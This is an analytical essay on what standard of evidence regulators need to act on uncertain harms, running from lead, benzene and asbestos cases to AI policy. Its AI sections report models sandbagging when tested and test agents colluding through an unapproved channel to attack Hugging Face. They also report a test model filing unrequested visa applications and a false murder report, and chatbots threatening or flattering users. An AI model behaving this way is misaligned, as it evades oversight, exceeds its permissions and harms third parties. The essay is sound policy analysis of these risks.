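The EPA had calculations of how much lead people would absorb from city air, comparisons of people living in the same city or neighbourhood, and two laboratory experiments on volunteers. None of these was decisive. The population studies could not measure lead in the diet, and the experiments, which could, included only a few people. The majority held that "the inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies" could be enough, though "hunches or wild guesses" could not. This reasoning is sound when the studies have different weaknesses, as these did, because one error is then unlikely to explain all the results.

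The ruling was permissive, as the unequal standard is. The majority asked only whether the EPA's decision had a rational basis, and said it might well have upheld a decision not to regulate the lead.

### Benzene and significant risk

Four years later the U.S. Supreme Court demanded more evidence from a different agency, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets safety rules for American workplaces. In 1978 OSHA had cut the limit for benzene in the air from 10 parts per million to 1. Studies had shown that benzene, an industrial chemical, causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had much less evidence about exposures of 10 parts per million or below. Its policy for any carcinogen was to assume that no exposure was safe unless someone proved otherwise, and to set the limit as low as industry could manage. When it proposed the rule, it asked for comments on whether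 a limit of 1 part per million was feasible, but not on whether exposure to 10 was dangerous.

The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the rule by five votes to four, but no opinion won a majority. Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four justices, held that OSHA must first find that a workplace poses a significant risk and that a new limit would reduce it. In his view, a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. The four also rejected the policy of making industry prove that some exposure was safe, which returned the burden of proof to the agency. Only three of them, including Stevens, wanted OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not.

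According to *Safety Law—Occupational Safety and Health—The Benzene Case*, Stevens remarked at the hearing, "If you win this case, somebody may die as a result." He wrote in his opinion that agencies need not wait for deaths or prove a risk with anything close to scientific certainty. He considered a one in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water plainly insignificant, but thought a reasonable person might well consider a one in a thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol fumes significant. He also allowed agencies to use cautious assumptions that reputable scientists supported.

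Under his test, the harm may be very unlikely for any given worker, but the agency must be more than 50% sure that the risk is large enough to count. This can stop an agency from acting on the larger of two expected risks while letting it act on the smaller. Suppose an agency thinks there is a 40% chance that a chemical kills one worker in 100 and a 60% chance that it is harmless. The expected risk is 0.4%, but the agency cannot act because the chemical is probably harmless. Now suppose it is 60% sure that another chemical kills one worker in 1,000, and otherwise thinks it harmless. The agency may act, although the expected risk is only 0.06%. A regulator using the action threshold would put the first chemical ahead of the second if the costs were similar.

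Justice Lewis Powell, who joined most of the opinion, would also have required OSHA to show that the costs of its rule bore a reasonable relation to its benefits. His approach comes closest to comparing C with p × e × H. Justice William Rehnquist, who cast the fifth vote, thought Congress had left too much of the decision to the agency.

An H2O casebook reports that OSHA tried to make all its later rules conform to Stevens's opinion. Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) suggests that the demand for numbers could cause problems with aspects of climate change such as the cost of future technologies. The benzene decision interpreted a workplace statute, however, and did not overrule *Ethyl*, which interpreted a different statute.

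### Europe and the World Trade Organization

In 1998 the European Union banned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to healthy animals to make them grow faster. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass their resistance to bacteria that infect people. The manufacturer, Pfizer, argued that the authorities had misjudged the risk and misapplied the precautionary principle. The EU's Court of First Instance rejected all of its claims on 11 September 2002 (United Nations Environment Programme, 2002).

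Segnana's *Precautionary Principle* (2002) describes two limits the court set. The authorities did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or how serious the effects would be, but they could not rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", meaning scientifically unverified conjecture. They first had to get experts to assess the probability and seriousness of the harm. The political authorities then had to decide how much risk society should accept, and they could not insist on zero risk.

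The court thus separated a scientific judgment from a political one, as Jeffrey recommended, but it did not make the scientists' advice binding. The EU's own committee on animal nutrition had advised that virginiamycin posed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that first asked for action. The court allowed the authorities to depart from this advice because they gave reasons and supported them with other scientific evidence.

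A scenario that counts as plausible under the unequal standard might fail the *Pfizer* test, because a mechanism that merely fits accepted knowledge could still be unverified conjecture. The scenario would have a better chance if scientists had observed resistance passing between bacteria, or had a close analogue. European courts have kept the test, and Cuatrecasas' *Case Law* (2024) restates it for pesticides. Under EU pesticide law, the company bears the burden of proving that its product is not harmful before selling it.

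The World Trade Organization's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, known as the SPS Agreement, normally requires governments to have sufficient scientific evidence for measures such as a ban on imported fruit that might carry pests. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 lets them adopt a provisional measure based on the pertinent information they have. They must then seek the information needed for a better assessment and review the measure within a reasonable period.

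The WTO's Appellate Body enforced these duties in a 1999 dispute over Japanese rules that required exporters to test pest treatments separately on each variety of fruit. It held that a government must meet every condition in Article 5.7, and that Japan had failed to review its rules within a reasonable period. In a 2003 dispute about apples, it added that "insufficient" evidence means too little evidence for an adequate risk assessment. A government can't use Article 5.7 just because scientists are still unsure about a risk they have studied thoroughly. Whether the article applies therefore depends more on how much evidence there is than on how likely the harm is.

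How long a review can reasonably take depends on the case, including how hard it is to get the missing information. A government would presumably have longer to study a substance with a latency of 50 years than a pest that breeds every summer, but the long latency would not lower the amount of evidence needed at the start.

### Severity, latency and the date of the harm

| | Evidence required | Role of severity | Role of timing |
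|---|---|---|---|
| *Reserve Mining* | Reasonable medical concern | Graver harm justifies action at a lower probability | Imminent danger could justify immediate closure |
| *Ethyl* | Significant risk, shown by suggestive studies | Graver harm justifies action at a lower probability | Latency is a reason not to wait for certainty |
| Benzene, U.S. Supreme Court | Significant risk | Part of judging whether a risk is significant | No separate role |
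| *Pfizer* | Scientific assessment, more than conjecture | Authorities weigh it when setting the acceptable risk | No separate role |
| Article 5.7 | Pertinent information, where evidence is insufficient | None stated | Review within a reasonable period |

None of these authorities lowers the bar because a harm is far in the future. The two American appeal courts lowered it because the harm was severe, and treated latency as a reason why better evidence would come too late. This is the version of the unequal standard that depends on a harm's features. Latency does not lower the bar automatically. In Benzene, the justices who wanted proof on the balance of probabilities made no allowance for it, although leukaemia can also take years to appear.

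When the law does distinguish between near and distant harms, it often favours action against the near ones. In *Reserve Mining*, the court could have closed the plant at once if the danger had been imminent, but because the danger was slow, it gave the company several years to adapt. OSHA's statute similarly lets it issue an emergency rule without the usual public comment if workers face a grave danger, though the rule lasts only six months. OSHA issued such a rule for benzene in 1977, but an appeal court blocked it before it took effect. Requiring stronger evidence for every short-term harm would reverse this pattern.

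The D.C. Circuit also found support for the measures version in the Clean Air Act. One section of the Act required proof of an actual adverse effect before the EPA could list an air pollutant. The judges thought this reasonable because listing a pollutant obliged the states to carry out a long series of plans with little regard to cost. Congress required less proof in another section, which covered changes to the contents of petrol. Lead could harm the same people under either section, so the standards of proof differed because of what the government would do in response.

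### Warnings that regulators missed

Court rulings show which standard judges applied, but not whether it led to good decisions. For evidence of outcomes, supporters of precaution often cite *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a collection of case histories that the European Environment Agency published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. Asbestos and leaded petrol are two of its best-known cases. The table also includes benzene, with its first date taken from the court record.

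| | Early warning | First major action | Later action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898, a British factory inspector's report | 1931, British limits on factory dust | 1999, EU agrees to ban remaining uses |
| Leaded petrol | 1920s, doctors' warnings in the United States | 1973, phased reduction in the United States | 1996 and 2000, American and EU bans for road vehicles |
| Benzene and leukaemia | 1928, some experts suspect a link | 1978, limit of 1 part per million, which judges overturn | 1987, OSHA reissues the limit |

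In 1906 a French report described about 50 deaths among workers at an asbestos textile factory. By 1965 scientists had a plausible but unproven case that asbestos caused mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. *Late Lessons* cites a Dutch estimate that if the Netherlands had banned asbestos then, instead of in 1993, it would have spared some 34,000 of about 53,000 expected victims. The estimate depends on assumptions about what builders would have used instead, but even half that number would be a very large preventable harm.

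Leaded petrol came with a clearer early warning of slow, widespread harm. Several workers died in 1924 while making the additive. At a government conference the next year, the physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. Collingridge described the same dilemma more than fifty years later. According to the D.C. Circuit, the industry refused for years to accept the growing evidence against its product.

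Later research supported the judges who upheld the EPA. The agency had treated 40 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood (roughly a decilitre) as a warning level. The U.S. Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now uses 3.5 micrograms per decilitre to identify children with unusually high exposure. Average blood lead in the United States fell by more than three-quarters between the late 1970s and about 1990. The EPA's rule was only part of the reason, since new cars with catalytic converters needed lead-free fuel anyway and food companies stopped using lead solder in cans. In October 1982 the agency was still setting lead limits for small refiners, who challenged them in a case decided by Judge Wald.

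William Nicholson and Philip Landrigan estimated in 1989 that benzene exposures above 1 part per million between 1978 and 1987, during the delay in regulation, would eventually cause between 30 and 490 extra deaths from leukaemia. The range is wide because the risk at low doses remained uncertain, which was the problem OSHA had faced. But the estimate suggests that the higher standard of evidence led to deaths, as Stevens had feared.

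The asbestos and lead cases are good evidence against waiting for proof beyond dispute, but weaker evidence for acting on plausible scenarios alone. By 1906 people were already dying of asbestos dust, and by 1973 the EPA had three kinds of evidence about lead. Regulators could have done much better in both cases by promptly applying a standard well above plausibility.

### False alarms

Opponents of precaution reply with lists of scares that came to nothing. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 such cases in a chapter of the second volume of *Late Lessons*, and concluded that only four were genuine regulatory false alarms:

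- the American vaccination campaign against swine flu in 1976
- restrictions on saccharin, an artificial sweetener
- restrictions on food irradiation
- measures against southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease

They judged that most of the others involved real risks, risks scientists were still debating, alarms that never led to regulation, or regulations that replaced one risk with another. If they are right, many well-known examples of overregulation don't support the argument people use them to make.

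Their figure of four is open to several objections. It counts only confirmed false alarms, and some cases that scientists are still debating may turn out to be false alarms too. Their definition also excludes regulations that replace a real danger with a worse one, even though these leave the public worse off. An alarm can do damage without any regulation, if it frightens people away from something useful. Finally, the chapter appeared in a publication meant to draw lessons in favour of precaution, and someone with the opposite sympathies might have classified the doubtful cases differently.

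The four cases also show that acting on a false alarm need not be a bad decision. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu killed an American soldier, and officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic by the following winter. They vaccinated more than 40 million people. No pandemic came, and the vaccine caused about one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, per 100,000 people vaccinated. Suppose a pandemic would have done 100 times as much harm as the campaign, and vaccination would have prevented all of it. Vaccinating was then right if the chance of a pandemic was above 1%, even though the campaign would probably prove unnecessary. The feared harm was only months away, so a regulator who demanded strong evidence of short-term harms would have had to wait until the virus was spreading.

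*Reserve Mining* is hard to classify this way. The World Health Organization later found no consistent evidence that swallowing asbestos is hazardous, so the concern about drinking water may have been a false alarm. Inhaling asbestos is dangerous, but nobody knew how much of it the people of Silver Bay were breathing. Bright had called the probability of harm from the water low, and later findings do not show that he was wrong to order a gradual change.

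### When precaution does the harm

Precaution can kill people. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down its other nuclear power stations and burned more fossil fuel instead. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2019) found that electricity prices rose by as much as 38% in some regions. People used less electricity, including for heating, and more of them died in very cold weather.

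Neidell and his colleagues compared changes in prices, electricity use and deaths across regions. They estimated that higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold about 28% of the population. About 1,232 people had died as a result of the evacuation around the plant. They concluded that ending nuclear production had probably done more harm than good.

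The first of these estimates is valuable because analysts seldom measure the deaths that a precaution causes. But comparing it with the toll of the accident does not settle whether the shutdown was wrong, because closing the other reactors could only prevent another accident.

If we count only deaths and assume the shutdown would certainly prevent an accident, the action threshold is 1,280 divided by the number of people a second accident would kill. If a second accident killed as many people as the evacuation did, the threshold would exceed 100%, so the shutdown could not be worthwhile. If it killed 100,000 people, the threshold would be about 1.3% over the four years. The shutdown looks hard to justify unless regulators had reason to expect an accident much worse than the first, or to think another one quite likely. Counting deaths in the rest of the country and deaths from fossil fuel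 pollution would raise the threshold further.

The deaths from cold came within a few winters of the decision, while the feared accident might not have come for decades. A standard that requires strong evidence for short-term harms but only plausible scenarios for long-term ones would therefore have required strong evidence only for the deaths from cold, and Neidell and his colleagues could not provide that evidence until years later.

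### Comparing the United States and Europe

Famous cases are a poor guide to how precautionary a government usually is. James Hammitt, Jonathan Wiener and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (2005). They compiled a list of almost 3,000 risks, drew 100 at random, and judged for each year from 1970 to 2004 whether American or European regulation of each risk was stricter.

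Averaged over the sample, Europe and the United States showed no significant difference in precaution. There was some evidence of a modest shift towards greater European precaution after about 1990, but the most common pattern for a single risk was no change in which side was stricter. This counts against the popular belief that Europe is more cautious than the United States. It also suggests that general legal principles have limited influence on overall strictness, since the EU adopted the precautionary principle in its treaties in the early 1990s and the United States never did.

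However, the comparison measures how strict the rules were, not how much evidence regulators required, and a strict rule may rest on excellent evidence. A random sample also gives minor hazards as much weight as major ones, so the average could hide a large difference over one catastrophic risk. And the study does not show which side's rules worked better.

### What the record leaves out

The outcomes that would best test an evidential standard often cannot be observed. Suppose regulators receive 200 early warnings, of which 20 are real. They act on 60, of which 15 are real and 45 are false.

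| | Real harm | No real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators act | 15 cases, nothing happens | 45 cases, nothing happens |
| Regulators do not act | 5 cases, people are harmed | 135 cases, nothing happens |

Historians will easily find the five missed harms, because there are victims and documents. They will show that someone gave a clear warning every time, but they will not mention the 135 false warnings that regulators rightly ignored, some of which may have looked just as convincing. A critic of regulation will find 60 precautions after which no harm occurred, and may call them all false alarms, though a quarter of them prevented real harm.

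Judging the standard requires knowing the stakes as well as all these numbers. If the measures work completely, the 60 precautions cost 600 and prevent 15,000 of harm under the costs of Case B, but only 300 under those of Case A. Both sides of the debate tend to count false alarms and missed harms, which leaves out this difference.

Hansen and Tickner began with cases that people had already alleged to be false alarms, so their sample has the opposite bias from the rest of *Late Lessons*. Four out of 88 is therefore not an estimate of how often precaution goes wrong. That would require a sample of warnings chosen before anyone knew how they turned out, including warnings that regulators ignored. Hammitt and his colleagues selected risks at random but did not track what happened to people.

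Sometimes a harm that one country prevents happens in another, which makes the benefit of prevention visible. In the early 1960s an American regulator, Frances Kelsey, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide because she found the manufacturer's safety data inadequate. In other countries pregnant women took it, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. If every country had refused, the refusals might now be listed as needless delays. No such comparison is possible for a harm that spreads worldwide, such as damage to the ozone layer, because every country is affected.

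The benefits that a precaution prevents are just as hard to see. Patients don't know that a drug no company developed would have saved them, and nobody holds an inquiry into their deaths. Neidell and his colleagues could measure part of the harm from precaution in Japan only because electricity prices rose quickly and by different amounts in different regions. No such data exist for a technology that was never built.

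The record is also incomplete because some harms take decades to appear. Researchers can soon classify a warning about a food that makes people ill within days, but they may have to wait half a century to classify one like Case B. Recent warnings about slow harms are therefore either undecided or left out of the sample. This means the record offers the least evidence on grave long-term harms, for which the unequal standard sets its lower bar.

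## The dispute over evidence in AI regulation

Some harms from artificial intelligence are already before the courts, while others have never occurred. Politicians, companies and researchers therefore argue about both the dangers and how much evidence the law should require.

### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments at Bletchley Park in England, did much to spread the term "evidence dilemma". The dilemma is that if policymakers act on limited evidence, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but if they wait for stronger evidence, society may be unprepared, and a sudden leap in what AI can do might even make protection impossible. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is more pessimistic about early action, warning that premature measures may do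 harm and that ineffective ones may become entrenched.

In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), forty experts from around the world put more weight on the danger of delay. The panel warns that governments may get the evidence they need too late to use it. But it also calls the dilemma "serious but not insurmountable", since researchers can build harder tests and track how AI systems behave after release.

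In the waiting formula, the dilemma is a claim that q is low, meaning that decisive evidence will probably arrive after the deadline for action. This is more plausible for some harms than for others. According to Bengio and colleagues, there is already robust evidence of harm from AI-generated media, while the case for risks from future capabilities depends on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

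Lead and asbestos had the same effects whether or not anyone was testing them, but AI models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and in experiments some have performed below their ability when tested. This makes a reassuring test result weaker evidence that a model is safe. In signal detection terms, d′ (how well a test separates safe models from dangerous ones) falls, and it may fall furthest for the most capable models. Developers also keep much of what they know about their models private. The best systems improve noticeably within months, while a major law can take years.

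### California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down, and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes such as mass-casualty attacks. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress from California opposed it. In a letter quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, they told Governor Gavin Newsom that there was "little scientific evidence" of such harms from advanced models. Newsom vetoed the bill that September and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science".

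As the letter said, no AI model had caused mass casualties, but a regulator who waits for casualties before acting can never prevent the first catastrophe. The action threshold requires only that p exceed C/(eH). Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, but he objected that the bill selected models by their size and cost, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous. This objection is stronger than the letter's, because a rule that misses many dangerous models has a low e and therefore needs a higher probability of harm to justify it.

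State legislators have since passed narrower laws, several of which Jonathan Tam describes in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Since the start of 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they manage safety and to disclose critical incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also describes the three states' laws as concerned with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Such duties cost developers much less than a ban would, so legislators could justify them without first settling how likely a catastrophe is.

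### Evidence before commitment

According to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argue in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024) that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". Their standard therefore depends on how far a measure commits the government. A permanent ban would need strong evidence whether the harm was near or distant, while a cheap or temporary measure might need much less. This is close to the version of the proposal that ties the standard to the measure, and it doesn't support the version that ties the standard to how distant the harm is.

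Bommasani and his colleagues set four milestones for researchers and policymakers:

- Classify the risks of AI.
- Find out how much AI adds to each risk.
- Classify the possible policies.
- Draw up a plan that matches policies to different conditions in society.

They also favour a registry, testing, monitoring and incident reporting. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell reply that hardly anyone could disagree with the milestones, but that nobody can say when they have been met. They think existing work, including a public database of AI risks, arguably meets the milestones already. This is a fair criticism, since anyone who wants to delay a law can ask for a better classification. But it does not show that highly committal policies should need only weak evidence.

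### Marginal risk

AI's "marginal risk" is how much it adds to an existing danger. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wants governments to keep to existing regulation until they understand the marginal risk of AI compared with earlier computer systems.

The test measures harm correctly. Suppose the chance of a biological attack over some period is 2% without AI and 2.5% with it, and that an attack would cause a loss of 1,000. A restriction on AI can remove only the extra half a percentage point, which is worth 5 on average, so a restriction that costs 10 is not worthwhile. Someone who credited the restriction with preventing the whole 2.5% would value it at 25 and wrongly support it.

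However, the result depends on what the new model is compared with. If each new model adds half a percentage point to the risk from the model before it, every release passes the test. After ten releases, AI has added five points to the risk, with an expected loss of 50. A regulator should therefore compare a new model both with last year's model and with a world without such models. The test also covers only restrictions on AI. If requiring DNA manufacturers to screen orders for dangerous sequences halved the total risk of 2.5%, the benefit would be 12.5, regardless of who designed the weapon.

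Some risks from AI have no counterpart in earlier technology. Search engines can help someone look up a poison, but they can't escape their operators' control, so almost all of the risk of losing control of an AI system is marginal, meaning that it goes beyond the risk existing technology already poses.

Casado goes further and would allow new regulation only once the marginal risk is known. Marginal risk is a sound measure, but making knowledge of it an evidential standard favours inaction. A regulator who doesn't know whether AI adds half a point or five still has to choose whether to act, and waiting is worthwhile only if someone is likely to find out in time.

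### Biases in what researchers study

Casper and colleagues argue that the available evidence is a biased sample of the harms that exist. Companies disclose what serves their interests. For example, Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also prefer to study what they can easily measure. They can easily test whether a language model insults a group of people, but models trained not to do so still associate groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to detect.

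A record of success can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it exploded in 1986, and according to Casper and colleagues those successes helped lead engineers to neglect safety warnings. Researchers are also likely to overlook harms outside their own societies. Western work on fairness, for example, concentrates on race and gender, while in India caste, religion and language matter as well. And many researchers depend on the industry they study, since most academic computer scientists have worked for large technology companies or received money from them.

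These biases affect how much a regulator should infer from a lack of evidence. Suppose a harm has a prior probability of 10%. If researchers have looked enough to have a 90% chance of finding a real harm, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 1.1%. If they have looked so little that the chance was only 20%, finding nothing lowers it only to about 8.2%. A regulator that acts when the probability exceeds 5% should leave the product alone in the first case and act in the second, although "there is no evidence of harm" is true in both.

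Most of the biases on this list hide harms, but some exaggerate them. For example, a laboratory experiment in which a model lies to its developers attracts more attention than one in which it behaves well. So a regulator can't correct for these biases just by assuming that every harm is worse than it looks.

Casper and colleagues would correct it by collecting more. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Poor scientific understanding can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, they argue, but it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those produce the missing information. They propose 15 goals of this kind:

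- a government institute to study AI risks
- nine duties for developers, who would register their most advanced systems and document their basic features, internal risk assessments, independent risk assessments, plans to reduce risks, effects after release, security, computing power and shutdown procedures
- access to these documents for regulators, with a redacted version for the public
- a power for courts to compare a developer's documents with those of its competitors
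- labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and reports of serious incidents

By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine of the goals and partly adopted five, while the United Kingdom had adopted only the institute.

Casper and colleagues consider the downside of registration practically negligible, because at worst some companies do unnecessary paperwork. That is roughly right for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model. The larger doubt is whether governments can use the documents they receive, since documents do not raise q if nobody can assess them. The United Nations panel finds that most governments, even in advanced economies, lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology.

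### The demand for evidence of safety

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, said in a United Nations (2026) press release that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as it becomes more capable. He has argued that developers should have to show that their systems are safe, rather than leaving the public to show that they are dangerous.

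Both sides can be right about the same model, because there may be no strong evidence either that it is dangerous or that it is safe. The law then has to determine what happens. Bengio's rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, but it still needs a standard of proof. If the action threshold is 1%, the developer would have to show that the probability of catastrophe is below 1%, which takes far more evidence than showing that the model is probably safe.

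Nobody can do this convincingly at present. According to Bengio and colleagues, engineers in mature industries often have to meet numerical targets for reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that an AI system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. A strict demand for proof of safety would therefore stop the development of advanced AI until the science improved. Some campaigners want this, but C would then include everything that society loses by going without better systems, such as new medicines, which raises the probability of harm needed to justify the measure. The demand is easier to defend for a single use, such as letting an AI system control a power station, because society loses less from a refusal and the tests can resemble the real task.

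### High and low standards in use

Some people demand strong evidence of harms that are already occurring. Jacob Helberg, then an adviser at a Stanford research centre, called rules against AI discrimination "a solution in search of a problem" and said there had not been "massive evidence" of it. The United Nations panel, by contrast, finds growing evidence that poorly designed or tested systems contribute to discriminatory outcomes.

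Discrimination by hiring programs can go on for years without producing evidence that outsiders can see. A rejected applicant does not learn how the program treated everyone else, and the company that has the records has little reason to publish them. This weakens the case for a high standard here, which is that evidence about near harms soon arrives. If a regulator requires companies to test their hiring programs, q may rise quickly, but it stays low if the regulator waits for massive evidence before requiring tests.

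Developers have meanwhile applied a very low standard of evidence to a graver danger, the use of AI to develop biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing "could not rule out the possibility" that the models would help novices develop such weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It had clearly ruled out that earlier models were capable enough to need its stricter safeguards. It could not do so for Claude Opus 4, although it had not determined that the model needed them. OpenAI took similar precautions with ChatGPT agent that July, without definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice.

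Any product would meet the "cannot rule out" standard if it were taken literally, because no test can exclude every danger. The trigger works only if developers treat a danger as ruled out once its probability is below some level. It then resembles Stewart's rule, under which the regulator acts if the evidence leaves open a probability above p*. The companies' safeguards are also less restrictive than a ban, since they block certain requests and leave the product on sale. But the companies set the thresholds themselves, and the United Nations panel points out that no one outside the companies verifies them in a standard way.

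The evidence about hacking was more direct. In tests in early 2026, advanced models found many unknown flaws in widely used software, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The best of them reproduced 83.1% of a set of known vulnerabilities, compared with 22.6% for the best models a year earlier. Developers then limited access to selected organisations. They had seen what the models could do but were unsure who would use them, and criminals could break into software with the same skill that defenders use to repair it.

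Google DeepMind adopted both standards in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). The paper concedes that precautions based on limited evidence are more likely to backfire, but rejects waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm would be severe. For each risk, the company either starts work on a remedy or defers that work until it knows more about the relevant capabilities. Deferral is reasonable if the company will notice those capabilities in time, but it relies on tests to notice them, and models are learning to recognise the tests.

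Governments have acted on limited evidence too. According to *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026), the U.S. Commerce Department cited national security risks in June 2026 when it used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. Officials lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal negotiations. A short suspension needs less evidence than a permanent ban, but outsiders could not easily judge whether officials had enough evidence even for a suspension.

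The kind of measure explains the low standards in these examples better than the timing of the harms does. The standards are low mostly for measures that are cheap, temporary or voluntary. Unlike a legislature restricting other people's products, a company restricting its own does not have to convince anyone else.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). About 1,200 agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unapproved channel, and about 700 joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the evaluation would score them.

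Інше ТВ's *Бунт алгоритмів* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian news site, reports another case, in which an Anthropic test model submitted 20 visa applications to the U.S. State Department and sent the police a false report of a murder, without being told to do either. The article relies on another outlet's account, so this case deserves less weight than the one METR investigated.

Before these events, most evidence that AI agents would exceed their instructions came from experiments. Now there is a real case, with a victim and a detailed record. The table shows how far the Hugging Face attack supports different scenarios.

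| Scenario | Support from the attack |
|---|---|
| Agents leave a test and attack outside systems | Strong, since it happened |
| Large numbers of agents cooperate without permission | Strong, since it happened |
| A developer is slow to notice what its agents are doing | Some, since OpenAI identified its agents a week after the attack ended |
| Agents resist until nobody can regain control | Little, since OpenAI was able to intervene |
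| A novice builds a biological weapon with AI's help | None |
| AI causes human extinction | Only indirect, through the early steps |

Bengio and colleagues had written in February, using evidence from before December 2025, that AI systems were not yet capable enough for a loss of control. They defined loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The attack weakens the assumption that developers can reliably confine the agents they test, although it was not a loss of control in this sense.

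In the earlier example, a catastrophe requires three steps, each 30% likely, so its overall probability is 2.7%. If the attack raises the probability of the first step, in which agents escape their limits, to 90%, the overall probability triples to 8.1%, which could easily change a decision. But further escapes of this kind cannot raise it above 9% without new evidence about the other steps.

We can also infer less from this incident because OpenAI had asked these agents to hack, which makes an attack on the wrong target less surprising than it would be from an agent booking flights. A single incident does not show how often such attacks happen unless we know how many similar tests passed without trouble.

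The plausibility test requires an early step that people have observed, and the attack is one. The attack is also strong evidence of a harm that has already occurred, so a rule requiring developers to contain their hacking tests would meet the standards for both short-term and long-term harms. The case for a permanent ban on superintelligence, which Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed, depends on the later steps, and the attack provides little evidence about those.

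By December 2026 Congress had not chosen between such measures. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), the leading proposals included federal safety standards, continuous independent testing, mandatory incident reports and a "kill switch" for some systems. Інше ТВ reports that Anthropic has proposed a law under which a court could stop a model that threatens to kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Those figures set how severe the harm must be, but Congress would still have to decide how sure the court must be that the threat is real.

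### Companion chatbots

Millions of people now talk to chatbots for company or emotional support. The harms they may suffer are hard to classify as short-term or long-term, because some have already occurred and others may take years to build up.

The United Nations panel reports that at least 24% of American adults use AI chatbots for therapy or companionship. It cites studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions, and lawsuits alleging that chatbots contributed to deaths by responding badly to suicidal users. Chatbots that agree with whatever a user believes can encourage paranoid or suicidal thoughts. The panel also finds that chatbots can relieve loneliness in the short term about as well as human company.

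Evidence about the slower effects is much thinner. Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of companion app users show signs of greater loneliness and less social contact. According to The Guardian's *Deepfakes spreading and more AI companions* (2026), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its users show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. The same share of the more than one billion people who use conversational AI each week would be over 1.5 million. But a strong attachment is not necessarily harmful, and lonely people may be more likely to seek out a chatbot in the first place. The UN panel says that existing studies capture only snapshots, so nobody knows how the effects accumulate.

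A trial lasting a few weeks could show whether a chatbot companion causes short-term changes in mood. But researchers could hardly assign teenagers to use one for ten years, and even if they could, the results would come too late to protect them as children. The product would also have changed many times by then. As chatbots spread, it will become harder to find people who have never used one for comparison. The D.C. Circuit gave the same difficulty as one of its reasons for not waiting for certainty about lead. If the slow harms appear only after long use, then, as in Gans's model, someone has to be exposed before anyone can learn about them.

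Standard tests may miss harmful behavior in chatbots. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warmer. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing a user's false beliefs or giving unsafe medical advice, but they scored about as well as the others on standard tests. The warmth that people enjoy in a chatbot may therefore contribute to the danger it poses, both in a crisis and over years of use.

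The unequal standard gives no clear answer here because a single design change could prevent both short-term and long-term harms. Suppose the change has drawbacks worth 10, including lost comfort for users. It would prevent a 40% chance of short-term harm of 20 and a 10% chance of long-term harm of 60. A 40% probability is not strong evidence, and a regulator may not regard a long-term harm of 60 as grave, so the change could fail both halves of the standard. But the expected harm it would prevent is 8 + 6 = 14, which is greater than its drawbacks.

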